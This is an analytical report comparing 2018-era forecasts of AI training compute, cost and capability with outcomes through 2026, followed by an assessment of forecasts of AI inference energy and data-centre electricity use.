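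| Model | Date | Tenfold a year (petaflop/s-days) | Actual (petaflop/s-days) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 610,000 | 3,640 | 170× |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 420 million | over 116,000 | under 3,600× |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 34 billion | over 1.16 million | under 30,000× |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1.3 trillion | 10.9 million | 120,000× |

From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-6 Astra, the compute of the largest known run rose about 6,800-fold, or 2.7-fold a year. The estimate for Astra is uncertain. Epoch AI's least certain figures can be too high or too low by a factor of 31, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, and many of the newest leading models have no figure. Even if Astra's compute were 31 times the estimate, it would fall short of the extrapolation by a factor of about 4,000.

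The forecast also depends on where the line starts. Lohn and Musser extended a line that was fitted to OpenAI's data and passes far below AlphaGo Zero. For the date of GPT-3's release, the line gives 20,000 petaflop/s-days for the largest model, only 5.5 times the actual figure. By September 2026 it is about 10,000 times too high.

Compute for OpenAI's own language models grew faster. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites *New York Times* figures of 18 quintillion (1.8 × 10¹⁹) operations for GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra. That is a 50 million-fold increase, or 8.6-fold a year, not far below OpenAI's old trend. The GPT series could grow so fast because it started far below what companies could already afford. GPT-1 used only about 0.2 petaflop/s-days, a tiny fraction of AlphaGo Zero's total.

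### Actual spending and prices

Carey's range for hardware prices was accurate. It implied that a dollar would buy 1.2 to 1.8 times as much computing each year, and Epoch AI finds a gain of 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Gundlach estimates that computing per dollar improved about 11-fold from 2019 to 2024, based on a TPU v3 rented at $8 an hour and an H100 at $3.44. However, this estimate uses an H100 speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice what the chip reaches in 16-bit arithmetic when it doesn't skip zeros. A like-for-like comparison gives a gain of 5.5-fold, or 1.4-fold a year.

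At the H100's rental price, a petaflop/s-day costs about $83 at peak speed, compared with Lohn and Musser's $450. If GPT-6 Astra's training ran at a third of peak speed, the utilisation that OpenAI assumed in 2018, its cost would be

10.9 million × $83 ÷ 0.33 ≈ $2.7 billion

This rough estimate, which newer chips would lower, is about a seventh of the $20 billion that Carey thought a company could spend on one experiment. If the trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero, a run in 2026 would have cost about $110 trillion even with chips working at peak speed, more than five times the US GDP figure that Carey used. The trend therefore had to end, as Carey said and as Lohn and Musser also said, but it ended well before companies had spent all they could.

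Total spending on AI computing now far exceeds the sums that seemed extreme in 2018. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a single data centre, built by Amazon for Anthropic, at $35 billion. Parekh mentions a $750 billion compute bill in Anthropic's draft filing for its stock-market listing. These sums cover inference, experiments and many training runs, so they aren't directly comparable with Carey's limits on a single experiment.

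The supply of chips did not run out either. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At a third of its peak speed, it could complete a run of GPT-6 Astra's size in about 22 days, but it would need more than 7,000 years for the run that the old trend predicts for 2026.

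### What AI could do by 2026

AI became much more capable despite the slower growth in compute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI handles unfamiliar tasks. The model also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. It was weaker at operating ordinary software, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0.

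OpenAI considers the model the probable beginning of AGI, which it defines as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Brockman ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). But OpenAI is selling the product, and high test scores don't establish that a system can do most paid work. The scores do rule out the kind of disappointing plateau Garfinkel had described.

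Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capabilities index. It finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without long reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, the highest at its release, but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe that score in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

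Epoch AI describes training compute as growing a steady fivefold a year since 2020, so the faster rise did not come from faster growth in training compute. Reasoning models gain much of their ability from extra training in problem-solving and from using more compute on each answer. Compute alone is a poor guide to which model is better. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, over three times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than Opus 4 or GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspected that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

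### Which forecasts were wrong, and in which direction

| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman: the trend continues for five years | By 2023 the largest known run used 70 to 720 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, not over 100,000 times | Compute far too high |
| Carey: the trend becomes unaffordable within 3.5 to 10 years | It ended sooner, at a fraction of the spending limit | Correct as an upper bound |
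| Garfinkel: growth slows, and AI is disappointing when it does | Growth slowed, but capability kept rising quickly | Capability too low |
| *On AI and Compute*: a run of about 66,000 petaflop/s-days within five years | GPT-4 exceeded this after four years | None |
| Lohn and Musser: the trend breaks before 2026, and progress depends less on compute | The trend broke, but the largest runs still grew about 3,000-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra | Later growth too low |

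CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* correctly noted that compute was growing more slowly in the early 2020s than in the 2010s, but it made a similar mistake by saying that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing.

Garfinkel correctly predicted that growth would slow, but underestimated what smaller increases could achieve. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, compute rose 300,000-fold and AI went from classifying photographs to superhuman Go. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-6 Astra, compute rose only 6,800-fold, but AI went from a single board game to research mathematics and general office work. Better algorithms and data explain part of this. If algorithmic efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year, as Gundlach estimates, effective compute rose about 450,000-fold over the later period. If the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months, as Epoch AI estimates, it rose about 70 million-fold.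 Both figures apply gains measured on language models to the whole period, and they differ widely because the rate of algorithmic progress is disputed. Only the higher figure exceeds the 7.5 million-fold rise that Hernandez and Brown estimated for 2012 to 2018.

Garfinkel is still right on the narrower point that OpenAI's data alone should not make anyone much more confident that AGI will arrive soon. The trend in those data ended, and much of the later progress depended on developments, such as reasoning models, that a compute chart from 2018 could not have shown.

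The brain comparison appears to have been more accurate. Carey's median estimate for an 18-year-old's brain was 7 million petaflop/s-days. Grok 4 fell just short of that at 5.8 million, and GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI associates with AGI, exceeded it at 10.9 million, which is still close to the prediction. But the estimates for the brain ran from 200 petaflop/s-days to 70 trillion, so they would have included AGI at almost any scale of training since AlphaGo Zero.

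## Forecasts of deployment: how much inference, and how much electricity

In 2018, engineers could measure the energy of one inference, but they had to guess how many inferences people would want. Some forecasts and estimates from the following years were far too high because they left out hardware improvements or relied on a misunderstanding of how Google had developed a network. Electricity use has still grown quickly. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* (2026) uses International Energy Agency (IEA) figures to put the consumption of AI-focused data centres in 2025 at 155 terawatt-hours (TWh, trillions of watt-hours), about 0.5% of the world's electricity.

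### Four factors

Forecasts of this kind multiply the energy of one inference by the number of inferences:

total energy = number of inferences × (operations per inference ÷ achieved operations per joule) × data-centre overhead

The usual measure of overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, put the industry average at 1.58 in 2020 and the figure for large cloud companies at about 1.10.

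A company could measure three of the factors in 2018 for its own networks. It could count the operations in a network, run the network on a chip while metering the power, and read its data centre's PUE from the electricity bill. ResNet-50, for example, takes about 0.089 joules per picture on Nvidia's V100. At a PUE of 1.10, classifying a billion pictures a day would take

1 billion × 0.089 joules × 1.10 ≈ 98 million joules ≈ 27 kilowatt-hours

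which is slightly less than an average American household uses in a day. The rest of the server would add to this, but image classification at that scale would still hardly show in a large company's electricity use.

Forecasters had to guess both the number of future inferences and the number of operations in networks that nobody had invented yet. Errors in a growth rate also compound: if a forecaster expects use to double every year and it triples, actual use after five years is 7.6 times the forecast. A mistake about PUE matters much less, because PUE can't fall below 1.

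### Three minutes of voice search

A forecast of this type led Google to build its first TPU. In 2013, the company's engineers considered what would happen if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognising the speech. Jouppi and colleagues write in their 2017 paper that Google's data centres would have had to double. Their slides for a talk that August give a figure of two to three times the whole fleet for the same scenario if Google used only CPUs. The lower end of that range matches the paper if the figure is the fleet's total size, but if it counts only additional servers, the fleet would have had to grow to three or four times its size.

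The slides describe the scenario as preparation for a "success-disaster", so the three minutes were an assumption about a popular product, not measured demand. In both versions, the work would also run on ordinary processors. With the host server included, the TPU delivered 17 to 34 times the CPU's performance per watt on Google's mix of applications. At those ratios, work that would have doubled the fleet's electricity use would have added 3% to 6%. The saving would have been smaller for some networks. On LSTM0, one of the two recurrent networks in Google's tests, the ratio was about 4, so the same work would have added 24%.

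### Inference at Facebook in 2018

Park, Naumov and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Inference in Facebook Data Centers*, reported that the power used to run these models was rising rapidly, and expected inference to make up a significant part of future demand. They gave two reasons, which correspond to the first two factors in the formula: Facebook was using neural networks for more purposes, and the networks needed more computation and memory as they improved.

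Most of this inference ran on CPUs, which offered flexibility, availability and short response times. It was used to recommend posts and advertisements, analyse images and video, and process language. Recommendation models differ greatly from the image classifiers that chip researchers usually studied. They store a list of numbers for each of millions of items, such as pages a user might have visited. The tables holding these lists have more than 10 billion entries in total. To predict whether a user will click on something, the model looks up the relevant lists and combines them.

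These lookups take only one or two operations for each number the chip reads, while ResNet-50 performs about 300 per weight. By Horowitz's figures, reading a 32-bit number from DRAM takes at least 640 pJ and adding it to another takes 0.9 pJ. The operation count is therefore almost useless for estimating the energy of a lookup, and a forecast that applied an image network's operations per joule to Facebook's workload would have greatly underestimated its energy use.

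Park and colleagues also warned that models were changing so fast that hardware optimised for old ones could become inefficient. They asked for chips with high memory bandwidth, large on-chip memories and good performance on small batches. By 2021 Facebook was running production traffic on its own accelerator platform, which its engineers describe in *First-Generation Inference Accelerator Deployment at Facebook* (2021).

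### Phones and cars

Other engineers were preparing for inference outside data centres. The Notre Dame group wanted to run networks on wearable sensors, drones and cars. Dally's figures imply that a car with 12 cameras would need 338 watts for inference.

Phones did take on some of the work, but it used little energy. Patterson and colleagues found that the neural-network accelerator in Google's Pixel 6 used less than 1% of the phone's energy on a typical day. They assumed a generous upper limit of 5% for all machine learning on a phone. The world's 3.8 billion mobile phones used about 7.9 TWh in 2021, so machine learning accounted for at most 0.4 TWh. Google's servers alone used about six times as much for machine learning in 2020.

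Inference in cars could use more electricity than inference on phones, because each car needs far more power for it. At 338 watts each, ten million cars driven for an hour a day would use 1.2 TWh a year. That is less than 1% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

Some techniques moved in the opposite direction. The channel-by-channel convolutions of compact phone networks were spreading to Facebook's data centres by 2018.

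### Inference's share of AI computing

In its 2018 post on training compute, OpenAI wrote that inference still accounted for most neural-network computing, but it gave no figure. People usually quote the 90% figure from Amazon Web Services. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), an earlier report by Patterson's group, describes it as a share of machine-learning demand in the cloud, and also cites an Nvidia estimate of 80% to 90% of the "workload". Both companies sold inference hardware or services, and neither figure measures energy. Other writers have since applied the same percentage to cost and electricity.

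Google's figures are better because the company measured them. Patterson's group added up the energy used by all TPUs and GPUs in Google's data centres, including their servers and network equipment, for one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021. They also used profiling software to estimate how much CPU time went to inference. Patterson (2022) reports in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* that inference took three-fifths of the energy and training two-fifths in all three years. The training share includes research and development as well as the final runs.

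The difference between 60% and 90% can reverse a practical decision. The 2021 report gives the example of a network that takes twice as much energy to train but 20% less to run:

at 10% training and 90% inference: 2 × 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 92

at 40% training and 60% inference: 2 × 40 + 0.8 × 60 = 128

With the industry's split, the change saves 8% of the total energy. With the split that Google measured, it adds 28%.

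Inference probably took a smaller share at companies that mainly did research than at Google, which has several services with more than a billion users. Training and inference also overlap, since almost all the computing in AlphaGo Zero's training run was inference.

For 2025 and 2026 the evidence is indirect. Our World in Data thinks that inference probably dominates, noting that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 0.31 TWh, or 0.2% of the electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. But that figure covers only the final run of one model. According to Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), final runs make up less than a quarter of research and development computing at the three companies with estimates. If that also holds for xAI, developing Grok 4 took at least 1.2 TWh. Twelve developers using that much would account for about a tenth of the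 electricity used by AI-focused data centres in 2025. Inference therefore probably uses most of the electricity, but a share of 90% is still a guess.

### The alarmed estimates and Google's reply

Google ran an automated search through many candidate designs for a better translation network and found one called the Evolved Transformer. In 2019, Emma Strubell and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts estimated the emissions from this search at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car. More than a thousand papers cited their study.

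Google's figure was 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Patterson and colleagues attribute the difference to two assumptions. The Massachusetts researchers assumed older GPUs in an average data centre with average electricity, which made the result about five times too high. They also assumed that the search had trained every candidate at full size. Google had tested the candidates on a much smaller task and enlarged only the best, so this assumption raised the estimate by another factor of 18.7.

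Some later papers mistook the emissions of the whole search for those of training the finished network. That training took 120 hours on a TPU v2, cost $40 and emitted 2.4 kilograms, so these papers' figures were 120,000 times too high. Patterson's statement that published estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too high comes from estimates for this one network, so it does not mean that estimates of AI's energy use were generally that far off. Patterson's group calls the original mistake understandable, because outsiders had no access to Google's data.

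Patterson (2022), in *Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning*, quotes an October 2021 article in which Neil Thompson and colleagues calculated that training a model to cut the error rate on ImageNet from 11.5% to 5% would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. Patterson replied that efficiency improves too quickly for such extrapolations. Over four years, the energy needed to train a translation network of constant quality had fallen 83-fold. A better network contributed a factor of about 4, newer chips 14, and a more efficient data centre 1.4. This comparison favours a large reduction because its baseline is a GPU that Nvidia had not optimised for neural networks, in an average company data centre.

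Forecasts for data centres as a whole had also been too high. In 2010, analysts expected data centres' electricity use to grow 70% by 2018. It grew 6%, while computing capacity grew 550%, so the energy per unit of computing fell to about a sixth. In 2018, Park and colleagues repeated a claim that the world's data centres, if they were a country, would rank fourth in power consumption, behind China, the US and the EU. Even in 2025, data centres used only 485 TWh, about half as much as Japan.

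Patterson's group predicted that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink before 2030 if everyone adopted efficient networks, chips and data centres and used clean electricity. Machine learning had stayed at 10% to 15% of Google's energy use for three years, although it accounted for 70% to 80% of the company's floating-point operations.

The electricity used for training has instead risen. Patterson's group put GPT-3's training at 0.0013 TWh, or 0.012% of the 10.8 TWh Microsoft used in 2020. Training Grok 4 five years later took 0.31 TWh, about 240 times as much. A shift to renewable electricity has not offset the increase. Ostrovsky estimates that the non-renewable share of data centres' electricity rose from about 60% in 2020 to 65% in 2026. Patterson's group was right about the errors in published estimates, but developers used the efficiency gains to train much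 larger models instead of saving energy.

### What a chatbot query uses

Google published one of the first detailed company figures in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025). The table lists it alongside figures that Our World in Data collected and one from Ostrovsky.

| Request | Energy (watt-hours) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Median text prompt to Google's Gemini | 0.24 | Google |
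| Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 | OpenAI's chief executive, without a breakdown |
| Typical ChatGPT query | 0.3 | Epoch AI estimate |
| 100-word message to a free chatbot | 0.6 | Ostrovsky, including a share of development |
| Query with 7,500 words of input | 2.5 | Epoch AI estimate |
| Query with 75,000 words of input | 40 | Epoch AI estimate |
| Task for an AI agent | 1.1 | IEA estimate, GPUs only |
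| Task for an AI agent with reasoning | 50 | IEA estimate, GPUs only |

The figures for an ordinary query agree well and are close to the estimate by Oviedo and colleagues for very large models. A query that takes 0.3 watt-hours, or about 1,100 joules, uses roughly 13,000 times the energy estimated for classifying a picture with AlexNet in 2012. This is still a small amount, since an American household would have to send more than 400 messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%, even by Ostrovsky's higher figure.

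A median is a poor basis for estimating the total, because a few very large requests can use most of the energy. Suppose that 99 out of 100 requests take 0.3 watt-hours and the other one is a reasoning agent's task at 50:

(99 × 0.3 + 1 × 50) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.8 watt-hours

The average is 2.7 times the median, and the single large request takes 63% of the energy.

Agents also make it harder to estimate the number of inferences from the number of users. Mytton explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that software can now split one request into many calls to a model, with searches and checks in between. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, a user of Anthropic's coding agent reports using 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks of 2026. The model wrote only about 0.4% of them. Most came from the agent rereading its earlier work, since each step starts from everything it has done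 so far. Rereading stored context takes much less energy per token than processing new text, and the user assumed a tenth as much. The token count therefore overstates the energy use, but the number of requests the user typed would understate it far more.

### From queries to gigawatts

AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, more than ordinary chatbot queries can explain. At 0.3 watt-hours per query, that would be enough for 1.4 trillion queries a day, or about 170 for every person on Earth. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* calculates that replacing all conventional internet searches with simple AI queries would take less than 4 TWh a year. Most of the electricity must go to training, research, agents, images and video, and less visible uses such as recommendations.

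Epoch AI estimated the total by multiplying the number of AI chips that the main manufacturers had sold by each chip's rated power, and then by 2.5 to account for everything else in the data centre. The result was about 30 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State.

The factor of 2.5 is much larger than a typical PUE because it is relative to the power of the chip instead of the server. Epoch AI divides the power of an AI data centre among the GPUs, the rest of the servers, other computing equipment, and cooling and electrical losses. GPUs take about 40%. A forecaster who calculates electricity use from the operations per joule on a chip's datasheet, then multiplies it by a PUE of 1.10, will underestimate the total by more than half.

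The 30 GW figure is the power the chips would need if all of them ran at full load at once, so it measures capacity, not consumption. The IEA's 155 TWh corresponds to an average of 17.7 GW over the year. If capacity doubled during 2025, it averaged about 22 GW, and data centres would have used around 80% of it. That share is plausible, but the two organisations may not count the same facilities.

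The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, projected 38 TWh for generative AI in 2025, a quarter of the IEA's figure. It counted only systems that produce text, images and similar output, while the IEA's figure covers whole AI-focused data centres. Estimates for all data centres also differ, with S&P Global giving 788 TWh and the IEA 485. S&P includes cryptocurrency mining, which uses 150 to 200 TWh, but excluding it still leaves a gap of more than 100 TWh.

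Forecasts have also been wrong recently. Brookings cites an estimate that data centres' electricity use could approach 1,050 TWh by 2026. The IEA found that this use grew 17% in 2025, and another year at that rate would bring the total to about 570 TWh.

### When use grows faster than efficiency

The largest single sites show how fast efficiency is improving relative to use. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reported in September 2026 that the record power capacity of a single AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Over about the same period, Epoch AI found, the record computing capacity doubled every seven months. Converted to yearly growth:

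computing: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3

power: 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3

computing per watt: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4

Computing per watt therefore rose about 40% a year, the same as the long-run trend for leading chips. The table shows what happens over three years if efficiency keeps improving at that rate while computing grows 3.3-fold.

| Year | Computing | Operations per joule | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
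| 1 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 35.9 | 2.7 | 13 |

Better chips reduce the final figure from 36 to 13, but power still doubles about every ten months. Power would stop growing only if computing grew by no more than 40% a year, the rate at which chip efficiency improves.

This growth can't last long. At the same rate, the total would rise from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to about 390 GW three years later, more than a tenth of the world's average electricity generation. Forecasts for 2030 are much lower. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use 465 TWh that year, three times as much as in 2025. That implies growth of 25% a year, half the 2025 rate, and the agency cites shortages of memory chips, electrical equipment and grid connections. Ostrovsky writes that AI data centres in the US alone could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade. At full power, they would use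 876 TWh a year, nearly twice the IEA's figure for the whole world. Our World in Data notes that some critics consider the IEA among the most conservative forecasters of AI demand.

### Does cheaper inference raise demand?

When a technology becomes more efficient, people may use more of it because it costs less. Economists call this the rebound effect. If the extra use outweighs the saving, so that total consumption rises, it is known as the Jevons paradox. The outcome depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose that the price of an inference falls in proportion to its energy, and that demand follows

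number of inferences ∝ price^(−ε)

where ε is the elasticity of demand. Total energy is then proportional to price^(1−ε). If the price halves and ε is 0.5, people run 1.4 times as many inferences and total energy falls by 29%. If ε is 1.5, they run 2.8 times as many and total energy rises by 41%. At exactly 1, the extra use cancels the saving.

Recent figures fit a high elasticity of demand. The IEA reports that the energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. If all that electricity had gone to tasks of the same kind, the number of tasks would have risen 15-fold. Major providers reported only three times as many users and five times the revenue, so each user must have requested more work, or harder work. But these figures don't separate the effect of price from that of quality, because models also improved greatly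 that year and people might have used them more even at the old price.

According to Ostrovsky, more than 90% of American AI users have free chatbots, so a lower cost per query doesn't change what they pay, but it lets the provider offer more, such as longer answers or a larger model. The provider's decisions then account for much of the rebound.

The older evidence suggests an elasticity near 1. Between 2010 and 2018, data centres did 6.5 times as much computing with 6% more electricity. Machine learning's share of Google's energy use also stayed level from 2019 to 2021 while both efficiency and use increased. Patterson and colleagues suggest that budgets are the reason. A company that spends a fixed amount on inference will use every efficiency gain to run more of it, so its energy use will stay about the same. Part of the 2010–2018 saving came from moving work out of inefficient company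 data centres into the cloud, which can happen only once.

Budgets have grown since then. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected that figure to rise by 75% in 2026. This spending reflects what companies hope to earn from AI, so efficiency alone does not fully explain the rise in electricity use. Efficiency probably contributed by making services such as reasoning agents cheap enough to sell.

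A shortage of chips makes the rebound stronger in the short run. If demand for tokens is outgrowing capacity, as Epoch AI estimates, a provider that halves the energy per answer will serve more customers and keep its chips just as busy. Electricity use then depends mainly on the number of chips that manufacturers can deliver and data centres can power.
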